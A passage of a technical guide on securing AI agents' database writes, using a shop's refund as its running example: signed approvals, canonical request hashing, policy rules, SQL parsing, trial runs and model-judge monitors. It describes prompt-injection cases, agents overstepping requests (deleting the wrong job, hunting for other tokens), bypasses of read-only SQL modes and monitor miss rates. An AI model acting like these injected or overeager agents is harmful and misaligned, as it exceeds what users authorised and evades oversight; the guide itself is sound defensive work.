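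Even with clear boundaries, a signature made for one purpose may work for another. Suppose the gateway uses one key to sign both approvals and refusals, and both contain the same fields in the same order. A signed refusal would then pass as an approval. A purpose label, which cryptographers call a domain separator, prevents this. The label is fixed text at the start of the signed bytes, such as `write-approval/1`, and the executor accepts no other label. The number lets the builder change the format later without confusing old approvals with new ones.

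Syed and Silaghi use separate labels for a step's identity, its stored result and the seal over a whole record, so a hash of one kind cannot be used in place of another. In their tests, the system detected all 1,470 changes they made to the meaning of recorded data and flagged none of the 120 controls.

### Signing and verifying, step by step

The parts fit together as follows, where `+` joins byte strings and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function:

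```
field(x)  = length of x in bytes, then ":", then x
digest    = SHA-256( field("write-request/1") + field(canonical request) )
approval  = field("write-approval/1") + field(digest) + field(nonce)
            + field(expiry) + field(key identifier)
signature = Sign( gateway's private key, approval )
```

The gateway produces the approval in five steps:

1. It parses the request strictly and refuses duplicate fields, unknown fields and values of the wrong type.
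2. It fills in defaults, normalises text and adds the facts from its own records.
3. It writes the canonical form and computes the digest.
4. It runs its policy and semantic checks on the fields it has just encoded, not on the agent's original text.
5. If the checks pass, it builds the approval, signs it and sends it to the executor with the canonical request.

The executor then verifies it:

1. It looks up the key identifier in its own list of accepted keys. That list also fixes the algorithm and the kinds of write that each key may approve.
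2. It verifies the signature over the approval bytes exactly as they arrived.
3. It checks the purpose label, the expiry and the nonce.
4. It encodes the request that it is about to carry out, computes the digest and compares it with the one in the approval.
5. It performs the write from those same fields.

If any step fails, the executor refuses the write. The algorithm must come from the executor's list because an attacker who controls the message could otherwise choose a weaker method, or none. The fourth step catches a change to the request after approval, but only if the fifth step uses the same data. Otherwise, the executor could verify one copy of the request and carry out an altered one.

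### HMAC or Ed25519

The `Sign` step can use HMAC with a shared key or a public-key scheme such as Ed25519, which RFC 8032 specifies. The main difference is that an HMAC verifier holds the signing key and could forge an approval, while a public-key verifier needs only the public key, which can't be used to sign.

| Question | HMAC | Ed25519 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a valid approval? | Anyone with the shared key, including the executor | Only the holder of the private key |
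| Who can verify one? | Only holders of the shared key | Anyone with the public key |
| What does a thief gain from the executor's copy of the key? | The ability to forge approvals | Nothing, because the public key is not secret |
| How long is the result? | 32 bytes with SHA-256 | 64 bytes |

HMAC is less of a weakness than the table suggests when the shop has a single executor, because an attacker who controls that executor already has the database login and does not need to forge anything. The risk is greater if the shop runs separate executors for refunds, stock and salaries that share a key, since an attacker who breaks into the stock executor could forge approvals for the other two. Separate HMAC keys would fix this, but the gateway would then have three secrets to protect and replace. With Ed25519, all three executors can hold the same public key.

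Ed25519 depends on each executor having the right public key. Anyone who can replace that key on an executor's machine can approve writes with their own key, so the list of accepted keys needs the same protection as the executor's code.

HMAC is faster than public-key signatures, but speed is rarely a good reason to choose it. Rajagopalan and Rao measured about 0.1 milliseconds to create a public-key signature and slightly less to verify one on an ordinary eight-core machine. They used ECDSA, an older scheme that needs a new secret random number for each signature. If a program repeats that number, an observer can calculate the private key. Ed25519 derives the number from the key and the message, so a poor random generator cannot cause this failure during signing. Ed25519 therefore seems the better default for a new gateway.

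### Authenticated Workflows: signing the policy with the arguments

In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao have the caller sign its arguments together with an identifier for the policy that governs them. They write the core of the scheme as follows, where `||` means joining:

```
Invocation = (Args, Policy, MAC)
MAC        = Sign(K, Args || Policy)
```

The receiver verifies the signature, retrieves the policy, checks that it is the one named in the signed data, and then decides whether the call satisfies it. In the refund example, an attacker who replaced the identifier of the 100-euro policy with that of a more generous one would invalidate the signature. The identifier should name a fixed version of the policy. If it names only "the refund policy", an administrator who edits that policy also changes what existing signatures refer to.

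The formula does not specify how to mark where the arguments end and the policy begins, so an implementation has to add length prefixes or a structured encoding. It also leaves out the caller, the operation and the session context, which the signature covers in the full protocol. Each call includes a sequence number, and the receiver refuses any number that is not higher than the last one it processed. This stops replays without a growing list of used nonces. But if an agent sends two calls at once and they arrive in the wrong order, the receiver will refuse the one with the lower number even though it is valid.

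Rajagopalan and Rao allow `K` to be either a secret key or a private key. Their claim that callers cannot later deny their calls holds only with a private key. Their system gives each tool its own key pair and each user session a temporary one, which limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key.

The receiver combines the organisation's policies with those of the resource, rather than relying only on the policy the caller chose. It allows only what all the policies allow, denies anything that any of them denies, and applies the strictest limit. If the shop allows refunds of up to 100 euros and the support department sets a limit of 50, the effective limit is 50. Adding a policy therefore never widens anyone's rights, but losing one can, because an absent policy contributes no constraints in this design. If the department's policy were missing, the limit would go back to 100. In Fatmi's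 *Faramesh*, a missing policy leads to denial, which is safer for writes.

Policies can also require proof that an earlier step took place, so that the agent cannot skip the step by claiming it happened. The service that performs the step signs its result, and a later call must present that signed statement, called an attestation. For example, before allowing a refund, the shop could require an attestation from the warehouse that the returned parcel has arrived.

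Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack and refused no legitimate request in 174 test cases of their own. It also blocked their recreations of two publicly reported attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on a GitHub server that gives agents access to tools.

These results are weaker than they sound. The 174 cases come from 18 explicit attack variants, repeated across agent frameworks and configurations, and the evaluation section does not state how many of the cases were legitimate requests. The same researchers chose both the attacks and the policies meant to stop them.

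The paper's classification of the attacks is more informative. Of 11 attack patterns, it lists only one, session fixation (tricking a victim into using a session that the attacker already knows), as blocked by the cryptographic design. Policy rules blocked the other ten, including prompt injection and the confused deputy. This undercuts the paper's claim that an attacker would have to break cryptography and could not succeed with clever prompts, because an attacker whose prompt leads to a request that the policy permits does not need to break any cryptography.

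### Faramesh: one hash for differently worded requests

RFC 8785 removes differences in how programs write JSON, and Fatmi also tries to remove differences in wording. His system converts every request into a "canonical action" with seven fields: the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the possible extent of its effects, and the context. The operation comes from a fixed vocabulary. In his example, a sentence asking to deploy the payments service to production, a tool call with the words `deploy` and `prod`, and another with `release` and `production` all become the same action with the same hash.

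Putting requests in a fixed form helps stop an agent from getting around a rule against changes to `production` by writing `prod`. It also helps stop a retry with slightly different wording from carrying out the action twice. Auditors benefit because each log record links the hash of the action to the policy version, a hash of the system state and the decision. If the organization also keeps the policies and the state behind those hashes, it can later check whether last month's refunds would pass under a stricter limit, without repeating any of them.

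The conversion has to happen before the gateway decides, so its errors affect every later check. Replacing `prod` with `production` takes only a lookup table, but turning a free sentence into seven fields requires interpretation. If a language model does it, the same sentence may not always produce the same action. Accepting only structured tool calls is safer for writes to storage.

A greater danger is that the conversion merges requests that differ in effect. Fatmi requires requests with the same effect to get the same hash, but an approval also depends on requests with different effects getting different hashes. He asserts this second property when discussing an example but does not include it in his four formal requirements. His determinism test, in which 10,000 requests produced a single hash, measures only whether requests that should match do.

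His sample trace shows how merging can go wrong. It gives two emails the same canonical bytes, although one has an extra space at the end of its text and an additional field set to `null` (empty). This is probably harmless for an email. But in a database update, `null` often means "erase this value", while leaving the field out means "keep it". If the gateway dropped null fields from updates to customer records, one approval could cover both erasing a phone number and keeping it. A space at the end can matter too, for instance in a stored password.

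If the executor performs the canonical action, the write matches what the gateway approved but may differ from what the agent requested. If it performs the original request instead, it may make a change that the gateway never checked.

Repeated requests raise a similar problem. Faramesh carries out an action with a given hash only once unless the policy explicitly permits repetition. This protects against accidental retries, and none of the million duplicate requests in Fatmi's benchmark ran twice. But suppose a customer reports one broken glass in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the employee requests a refund of 5.00 euros on order 7319 each time. If nothing else in the two requests differs, they have the same hash, and Faramesh treats the second as a duplicate.

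Syed and Silaghi instead include the previous step and the attempt number in a step's identifier, so the same call at two points in a task has two identifiers. They accept that this prevents some reuse of stored results. For refunds, the canonical form could include a request identifier that the employee's client creates for each new instruction and keeps through any retries. A retry would then have the same hash as the original request, while a second genuine refund would have a different one.

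Failing to merge two equivalent requests usually does less harm than merging two different ones. If the policy lists what it allows and refuses everything else, an unfamiliar spelling leads only to a refusal. An incorrect merge, however, can let through a write that nobody approved. The builder should therefore keep a short, reviewed table of equivalent terms for each tool and leave all other values unchanged. The tests should include pairs of requests that must have different hashes as well as pairs that must have the same hash.

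### A valid signature on a harmful request

Rajagopalan and Rao describe an agent that reads a financial document containing a hidden instruction and then asks for a file called `credentials.db`. The agent is properly registered and signs the request with its own key, so the signature verifies. A policy rule stops the request because the file name contains the word "credential". The same rule would not protect a password stored in a file with an ordinary name.

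A similar instruction in a customer's message could lead the shop's agent to request a refund of 42.00 euros on order 7319 when the employee had asked only for a summary of complaints. The gateway would record the correct caller, user and session. If the order had not changed and the customer was below the daily limit, the gateway would sign the approval and the executor would accept it.

The planted refund has the same canonical form as one the employee wanted, apart from values such as the session and the nonce. Stronger keys or a stricter encoding would not distinguish the two, because none of the signed fields contains what the employee asked for.

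## Checking by rule what a write would do

A gateway can test much of a request against fixed rules before it signs anything. These checks are deterministic, meaning the same request always gets the same result under the same policy and stored data. The simplest check covers only the type of each argument, and the most thorough runs the write in the database, then undoes it. The table lists faulty versions of the refund of 42.00 euros on order 7319, with the first check that would catch each one.

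| Fault | First check that catches it |
|---|---|
| The amount is the text "forty-two" | Schema and types |
| The agent asks to delete the order | Allow-list of operations |
| The amount is 420.00 euros | Policy rule on the arguments |
| The customer has already had 60.00 euros today | Policy rule that reads stored data |
| The agent's SQL changes every order instead of one | SQL parser |
| A leftover trigger credits the customer's balance twice | Trial run |
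| The order is 7391, whose customer has had no refund today | None of them |

The last refund breaks no rule, so catching it takes a comparison with the employee's instruction, often by a language model or a person.

### Types, allow-lists and policy rules

A schema check compares the arguments with a declared list of names and types. For the refund, the schema might require an order number made of digits, an amount with two decimals and a currency from a short list. It should also require the amount to be positive, because a refund of minus 50.00 euros would lower the customer's refund total for the day and make room for another refund.

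An allow-list names the operations that an agent may request, such as `order.read` and `refund.record`, and the gateway refuses everything else. The list doesn't distinguish a refund of 42 euros from one of 42,000. It also offers little protection if one of the listed operations accepts arbitrary SQL, because the agent can use that operation to do what any of the others do.

Policy rules combine conditions on the caller, the object and the arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the manual for Amazon's agent gateway, gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only of 500 dollars or less. The rule tests `amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly 500 dollars, which the written policy allows. This mistake blocks a permitted refund, but it would be just as easy to write a rule that allows a forbidden one. The builder should test the shop's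 limit with 99.99, 100.00 and 100.01 euros.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these rules can use the caller's identity and the arguments of the call, but no stored data. Such a rule could cap a single refund but could not add up the customer's refunds for the day. AWS also offers rules that depend on earlier calls in the same session, such as one that allows a transfer only after the agent has looked up the same account's balance. These rules would still not take into account a refund that a colleague recorded in another session.

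### Rules that read stored data

Many refund rules depend on facts about the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a customer who paid by credit card and insists on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make that refund. The paper's system, Agent-C, looks up the order and allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. With Agent-C, the agent refused the request.

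*LedgerAgent* (2026) applies a similar rule to data the agent has already read. The system stores the results of each read in typed fields and compares a refund's proposed destination with the payment methods recorded for the order. In its example, a customer who paid with a gift card asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The check sends the request back with a reason, the agent explains the policy, and the customer accepts the gift card.

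Reading typed fields is safer than reading the conversation, where anyone can claim to have paid by Mastercard. But the stored fields are a copy, and the order may have changed since the agent read it, so the gateway should read the order again before a write that moves money.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses narrow permissions, called grants. Each grant specifies, among other things, the caller, the customer organisation, the resource, the operation, the destination, a maximum amount with its units and a period of validity. It must match the effect it authorises exactly, without wildcards. A machine-checked proof shows that every call the system admits has a valid grant for each of its effects and, where the policy requires approval, an unused confirmation.

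The proof relies on each tool having a contract that lists its effects. If the contract for the refund tool left out the trigger that updates the balance, the proof would still hold, but no grant would cover the change to the balance.

These rule sets can be short. For the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, *LEANGUARD* uses 17 rules for 16 tools. The rules require, for instance, that the customer owns the order, that the agent has read the order's status before writing, and that the customer has confirmed the change.

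Translating a written policy into rules can go wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically. From a sentence requiring agents to authenticate each customer first, the system extracted a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools for logging in. A check for rules that block themselves exempted those two tools. Without the check, somebody would soon have noticed that nothing worked. A rule that permits too much is harder to notice, because every legitimate request still succeeds.

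Another sentence in the same policy begins with "Generally". A rule has no equivalent of that word, so a person has to decide what the exceptions are before anyone can enforce the policy.

### What a parser can tell about SQL

Some agents write their own SQL instead of calling named operations. A gateway can parse each statement into its parts: the command, the tables, the columns and the conditions. Consider a statement meant to mark order 7319 as refunded:

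```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded';
```

A parser shows that the statement has no `WHERE` clause, so it would change every order in the table. The gateway could require a condition on a single order number and refuse any table or column that the task does not need. The parser cannot determine how many rows a more complicated condition will match, because that depends on the data.

*GRID* (2026) applies the grammar while the model is still writing. The system blocks any token that could not lead to a permitted statement, so an agent with read-only rights cannot produce a `DELETE`. Its formal analysis finds that no filter that works from left to right on a context-free grammar can enforce permissions on individual columns, because a query usually lists its columns before it names the tables they come from. The database's own column permissions avoid this problem because the database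 checks them after it has identified the tables.

A parser in the gateway helps only if it interprets a statement the same way the database does. SQL dialects have different rules for quotation marks and comments, and a parser may be built for an older version of the database. Some gateways have not parsed statements at all. The entry for *CVE-2025-59333* in OSV, a public vulnerability database, describes a tool server that classified a request as read-only by its first word, although the database would run every statement in the request. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that a request with several statements could bypass the read-only mode of Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL tool server.

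The opening word can mislead even in a single statement. `SELECT` normally reads data, but `SELECT record_refund(...)` calls the shop's stored procedure and records a refund.

If a builder has to accept free-form SQL, the gateway should use the same version of the parser that the database uses. It should also forward a statement generated from the parsed form, so that the database never receives text the gateway failed to parse.

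### Why the text does not fix the effect

The statement that records the refund might look like this:

```sql
INSERT INTO refunds (order_number, amount, currency)
VALUES ('7319', 42.00, 'EUR');
```

A write names one table, but its effects depend on definitions stored in the database. According to PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, a trigger that runs before an insertion can change the row or skip it. The gateway might therefore approve 42.00 euros while the table receives 40.00 or nothing. A trigger can also run commands that fire other triggers, with no direct limit on the chain's length. Some triggers run once per statement even if the statement changes no rows, so an update that matches no rows can still have an effect.

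Database triggers can also enforce rules. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that generates databases for agent tasks, some triggers run before a write and reject it if it breaks the policy, and others run afterwards to add audit records or deduct stock.

Deletions can spread through foreign keys, which link rows in different tables. Suppose an employee asks the agent to remove a duplicate customer record. If the foreign keys cascade deletions, deleting it may also delete order 7319 and its refund, which lowers the day's refund total. PostgreSQL carries out cascades as ordinary commands, so they also fire triggers. If one of those triggers blocks a deletion, a refund may be left pointing to an order that no longer exists.

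A view looks like a table but is a stored query over other tables. A write to a view goes to an underlying table or to a trigger that can do something else, so an allow-list of table names has to account for the tables and triggers behind each view. Stored procedures hide even more, because the calling statement contains only the procedure's name.

### Running the write and undoing it

A gateway could read all these definitions and work out their combined effect, but running the write is usually simpler. The trial takes place in a transaction that ends in a rollback:

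```sql
BEGIN;
-- read the customer's refunds and balance
INSERT INTO refunds (order_number, amount, currency)
VALUES ('7319', 42.00, 'EUR');
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
-- read them again and compare
ROLLBACK;
```

For the refund, the comparison should show one new row of 42.00 euros and a balance 42.00 euros higher. If the balance has risen by 84.00 euros, the gateway refuses the request, whatever the cause.

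Only the executor has the credentials to write, so it has to run the trial for the gateway. The executor cannot use `record_refund`, which requires a signed approval that does not exist yet. The builder needs a second procedure that makes the same insertion, reports the changes and rolls them back itself, because a caller left to do the rollback could commit instead.

PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* explains that the database does not check deferred constraints until the commit, so a trial that never commits would miss any violations. The third command in the example, `SET CONSTRAINTS`, switches these constraints to immediate, which makes the database check the outstanding changes at once. It also runs triggers that would otherwise wait until the end of the transaction.

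A rollback does not undo anything outside the database, so a trigger that sends an email will send it during the trial. If such triggers exist, the trial should run on a copy of the database with no network access. PostgreSQL also does not reclaim numbers that a rolled-back transaction took from a sequence, a counter often used for row identifiers. Each trial can therefore leave a gap in the numbering, which matters if the shop needs unbroken invoice numbers.

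The comparison also covers only the tables that the gateway reads, so it will miss a trigger's change to a loyalty account if the table holding that account isn't among them. The executor should run the trial and the real write under the same database account, because triggers normally run with the rights of the account that fired them and may behave differently under another.

Finally, the data may change between the trial and the real write. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) avoids this by running the write only once. Its PostgreSQL system locks the registered tables before the first reading, makes the change, compares the result with that reading, and commits the same transaction or rolls it back. Other writers to those tables have to wait, so this suits a quick automatic check better than one that waits for a person.

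### Typed operations and checks in the database

Many of these problems disappear if the agent cannot write SQL. With a typed operation, a programmer writes the statement once and the agent supplies only values, such as an order number and an amount. The gateway then has no SQL to parse. Datadog Security Labs points out that builders often want more open-ended tools for agents. That is a better argument for open-ended queries than for open-ended writes, since a shop's agent probably needs to make only a few kinds of write.

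Where free-form SQL is still allowed, the gateway should accept one statement per request. PostgreSQL's parameterised calls allow at most one command, which its documentation describes as an extra defence against SQL injection. A single command can still call a procedure that writes. In 2026, AWS fixed a flaw in the read-only mode of its PostgreSQL tool server. It describes a dedicated database account with only the necessary privileges as the strongest control. The database then enforces those privileges whatever SQL it receives.

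Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, argue that rules should go into the database too, because agents write SQL for a single task and bypass the application code that used to contain the checks. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write SQL for six changes, each governed by a rule that the database did not enforce. Each model wrote each change five times. When the prompt did not mention the rules, none of the 60 results contained a check.

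The prompt then listed all six rules. In 40 of the 60 results, the model added a condition to the statement so that, if the write would break the rule, it changes nothing and raises no error. An agent that doesn't check how many rows changed might then tell the employee that the refund went through. Another 15 results checked the rule and raised an error if it was broken, four had no check, and one was empty. Kalumin and Deshpande classified the SQL by reading it. They call the experiment a small probe, but it gives little reason to rely on an agent to enforce the shop's limit.

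PostgreSQL can enforce simple limits with a `CHECK` constraint, such as `CHECK (amount > 0 AND amount <= 100)`. But the constraint applies to one row at a time, so it cannot add up a customer's refunds for the day. A trigger or a stored procedure can do this, but it must handle simultaneous writes. Otherwise, if two refund requests of 60.00 euros for the same customer arrive together, each check can add up the committed refunds, find none and pass, and the customer receives 120.00 euros.

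To prevent this, `record_refund` can lock the customer's row before it adds up the total, which makes the second request wait for the first. Kalumin and Deshpande note that locks like this work only among writers that follow the same convention. This is another reason to allow only one writer. If the builder uses a trigger, it should run after the insertion, because a trigger that runs before the insertion may read an amount that another trigger then changes.

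Database support for these checks may improve. Kalumin and Deshpande built an extension that enforces rules across several tables at up to 2.41 times the speed of the best existing method, but the prototype does not stop SQL that bypasses it. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that enforcing policies about which data may flow into a result added almost no overhead in five database engines. The measurement used TPC-H, a benchmark of analytical queries, so it is weak evidence of how much overhead checking would add to many small writes.

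### Authority closure

A trial run shows what a write does now, but a write can also let someone make other changes later. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in payments by software agents. In the paper's setting, a buyer approves a mandate that names the payee, the currency, a spending cap and a time window. The agent then asks the buyer's wallet, the program that holds the signing key, to sign a payment object. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, carries out the payment, and its code determines what the signed fields mean.

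Suppose the buyer wants to pay a coffee shop at most 25 dollars in the digital currency USDC by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that names the shop's address, 25 USDC, the right blockchain and a Friday deadline. Every field matches the mandate, but the permit creates an allowance instead of making a payment. The allowance gives the shop a standing right to move up to 25 USDC to any address. The Friday deadline applies only to submitting the permit, not to spending the allowance, so somebody who steals the shop's key a month later can send the money to any address.

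The researchers therefore compare the mandate with everything that the signed object makes possible. In symbols, with Allowed(M) for the transfers that a mandate M permits:

```
M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t0, t1])

σ respects M  if and only if  Auth_W(σ) ⊆ Allowed(M)
```

The mandate consists of a blockchain `c`, a currency `a`, a set of payees `Y`, a cap `κ` on the total, and a window from `t0` to `t1`. The signed object is `σ`, and `W` is whatever the buyer has already approved, such as an earlier allowance. The authority closure `Auth_W(σ)` is the set of all sequences of transfers that someone holding `σ` could cause without another signature from the buyer. The symbol `⊆` means that each of those sequences must also be in the allowed set. The permit fails because its closure includes a transfer to a stranger next month.

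Matching fields compares the values in the object but ignores what the contract does with them. Simulation runs only one of the possible sequences, the intended payment. For the permit, it finds no change in the balance and so reports no problem. Some payment services instead compare the object with requirements supplied by the merchant, which gives no protection against a dishonest merchant. A gateway would have the same weakness if it checked the refund limit against a daily total supplied by the agent.

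An object satisfies a mandate of this kind only if it fixes who receives the money, caps the total and limits when transfers can happen. Ordinary permits don't fix the recipient, so they are unsafe whatever values they contain.

The researchers' checker, Closure, computes a footprint for each object: the blockchain, the currency, the possible recipients, the largest possible total and the period in which transfers could occur. It accepts the object only if all of these are within the mandate. Closure uses a list of contracts whose code its builders know and trust. If an object depends on a contract outside the list, Closure treats the contract as able to send the money to anyone.

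To test it, the researchers generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 types and ran 62,979 programs that tried to move money outside the mandate. They found a violation for 1,680 objects and none for the other 450.

| Check | Objects accepted, of the 1,680 with a violation |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 840 |
| Simulation plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 |
| Matching fields | 570 |
| Matching fields and expiry | 295 |
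| Allow-list of addresses | 646 |
| Closure | 0 |

265 objects passed both the field-and-expiry check and the address allow-list. Only 90 of them had the coffee-shop flaw, in which every field matches but the object grants too much. Another 90 became valid before the mandate began, 55 could exceed the cap by a few of the currency's smallest units, and 30 were pairs that authorised the same payment twice. The allow-list also rejected 108 legitimate objects, while Closure rejected none and typically took at most 12 microseconds to decide.

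One test used a permit for 285.09 USDC under a mandate that expired after 46.4 hours. The permit passed field matching, the address allow-list and simulation. A test program submitted it immediately, then moved the full amount to another address 30 days after the mandate expired.

Closure's perfect score is limited evidence, because the researchers wrote the checker and most of the tests, and chose the kinds of fault. They acknowledge that the same oversight in both the checker and the tests could make them agree, and they added two checks. A fuzzer, a tool that composes its own sequences of operations, found violations in 49 of the 56 faulty objects it tried and in none that Closure accepted. It reused some of their test code, so it was not fully independent. They also weakened Closure's rules in 22 ways, one at a time. Their tests detected 21 of the changes, and the other made no practical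 difference.

The objects were artificial, so the figures do not measure how often real agents produce such faults. Ordinary transfers are also immediate in the model, although real ones can take effect later. In two local checkouts with a standard payment client, approved purchases went through and Closure rejected requests for the wrong payee. In one, it also rejected a charge of 26 USDC against a limit of 25.

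### From wallets to databases

You et al. tested no databases, so applying their result to one is an inference. The definition carries over well, so a gateway should check both what an approved write does immediately and what else it makes possible. The refund should make very little else possible, because its approval names one order and one amount, works once, and goes to an executor that checks its expiry.

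That expiry can still fail in the same way as the permit's deadline. If the executor checks it only when the approval arrives and then queues the refund, the write may happen days after the approval has expired. The executor therefore has to check the expiry immediately before it writes. A retry can also repeat the double-payment fault if the gateway signs two approvals for one refund, each with its own nonce. Both would pass the 100-euro limit because they total 84.00 euros. The request identifier created by the employee's client lets the executor recognise the second approval as a duplicate.

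The most dangerous writes are those that give someone lasting power, such as a new payout account for a customer, a new role for an employee, a recurring refund, or a trigger. A trial run of any of these shows a small change and no movement of money, much like a simulated permit. The gateway should treat each as a separate operation, with stricter rules than a single refund. A recurring refund, for instance, should name the account, cap the total and have an end date.

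Closure's method is harder to transfer to databases. It covers 13 types of object and one kind of effect, money leaving the buyer's account, and its contracts rarely change. A database has many kinds of effect, and any migration can alter its triggers and procedures. Working out the closure of arbitrary SQL is probably impractical, but a programmer can define a short list of typed operations and record the footprint of each: the tables it may change, the most rows and money it may affect, and the scheduled jobs that will later act on those rows. The gateway refuses any operation without a recorded footprint.

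The entries need review after every migration. If the canonical form includes the schema's version and the executor compares it with the current one, an approval issued before a migration can't take effect after it.

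## Judging whether a write fits the task

The agent may request a refund on order 7391 when the employee named order 7319. No rule catches this swap, so the gateway has to compare the request with what the employee asked for.

Some builders give the instruction and the write request to a second language model, which judges whether they match. The model can handle a vague instruction, but nobody can predict when it will be wrong. Other builders keep models out of enforcement and narrow the policy for each task until it permits few wrong writes. This gives the same result for the same request every time, but the policy covers only what somebody specified beforehand.

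### The case for a model judge

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before running a command. In its "auto mode", a classifier built on another language model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from an internal incident log, of actions that look reasonable until someone compares them with the instruction. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule against deleting jobs would have stopped this, but also the deletion the user wanted. Another agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did.

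The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its action, and it removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

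Under this restriction, if the user never mentioned a job number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the number in a query or invented it. A shop would often have the same problem. The request "Refund the customer whose vase arrived broken" contains no order number, so a judge with the same inputs could not connect the vase with order 7319. The gateway could look up the order and show it to the judge, but the record might include a note written by the customer, which would expose the judge to untrusted text. Passing on only typed fields, such as the product code and the delivery status, is safer.

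In Anthropic's published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, which the company counts as false alarms. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

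Later tests gave very different figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. The second figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because ambiguous instructions are the hardest cases for a judge, but they are also cases for which a builder would want one.

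Part of the 81 percent arose because auto mode does not run the classifier on edits to files inside the project, and many of the risky changes in the test were made through such edits. Auto mode allows them because users can review them through version control. Database rows usually have no version control, so a gateway that skipped checks on "routine" writes would lose complete mediation and could not easily reverse the damage.

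### The case for keeping models out

The main objection to using a judge is that it is a language model like the agent, so misleading text can affect it too. Tests with adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to a defence, support this objection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90 percent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence relying on the model eventually failed, while a filter in application code did not.

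*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone and Akidau, 2026) proposes putting all enforcement outside the agent's reasoning. The data owner sets the maximum grant, and a policy for a particular agent can only narrow it, much as added policies do in Rajagopalan and Rao's system. Millstone and Akidau did not evaluate production write controls or human approval, so their results provide little evidence of how well this approach works for refunds.

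A policy can also be specific to one task. Suppose the employee opens order 7319, clicks "refund" and types 42.00. Before the agent starts, the client can send the gateway a grant for a single refund of that amount on that order. If the agent then requests a refund for order 7391, the gateway can reject it by comparing the order numbers, without needing a model to interpret anything.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested a check of this kind, which limits each tool call to what the task needs. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attack episodes each. With the check in place, the smaller model requested the attacker's action in 64 percent of episodes and the larger in 84 percent. The check let through 1.3 percent for the smaller model and 7.7 percent for the larger.

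Their results for model-based defences are less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. Marking untrusted text and adding a language-model detector cut how often the agent obeyed the attacker from 67 to 12 percent of episodes for the smaller model, and from 86 percent to zero for the larger, which was better than the task-specific check achieved with the larger model. But these attacks were fixed in advance. In simulations with an attacker who kept trying, the same defences always failed eventually, while the task-specific check never let through a severe action. The simulations assume that model-based defences weaken with each attempt, and the researchers acknowledge that the larger model's results contradict this assumption.

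Narrow rules also leave a gap. In the simulations, the actions that still got past the strictest check were permitted ones with bad content, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that checking arguments further cannot close this gap.

Fixed rules also take less time and computation. *NOMOS* rebuilt a competing system in which a model reads the whole dialogue before each state-changing call. The rebuilt system made 347 model calls in 250 simulated airline conversations and lengthened them by 74 percent on average, whereas a fixed check took microseconds. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small fixed checks on tool calls can also raise the share of tasks that agents complete, because they stop writes that would leave the data beyond repair.

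A compromise is to let a model describe the request and let rules decide. *ActGov* (2026) uses the model only to fill in fields from a fixed list, such as where a parameter came from. Injected text cannot produce an arbitrary verdict, but it may still lead the model to choose the wrong label, which the rules will then act on. In the shop, the gateway can often identify a parameter's source without a model, for example by searching the employee's message for "7319".

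### The hardware keystore study

Sambrook and Sovio combine a prior commitment, a model judge and a human decision in one system, and they measured the judge separately. Their agents ask a hardware device to sign documents or code changes. A request passes through five layers:

1. **Identity.** The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, registers the agent and the keystore with each other in advance. An unregistered program cannot open a session.
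2. **Session.** The two sides agree on a temporary key and create a token that expires and allows a limited number of signatures. The token contains the user's exact prompt, recorded before the agent reads any outside content, and the agent cannot change it afterwards.
3. **Fixed checks.** The system checks the requested tool against an allow-list, counts signatures, compares the document with any digest registered beforehand, and notes whether the session has taken in outside content.
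4. **Judge.** A small language model compares the planned action with the user's prompt.
5. **Hardware.** The device signs, and the private key never leaves it.

If the operator already has the final document, the operator's software uses a tool hidden from the agent to register the document's SHA-256 digest before the agent reads anything. The third layer then refuses any other document within a millisecond. Sambrook and Sovio made each new digest replace the previous one so that an old entry could not authorise a substitute document later in the session.

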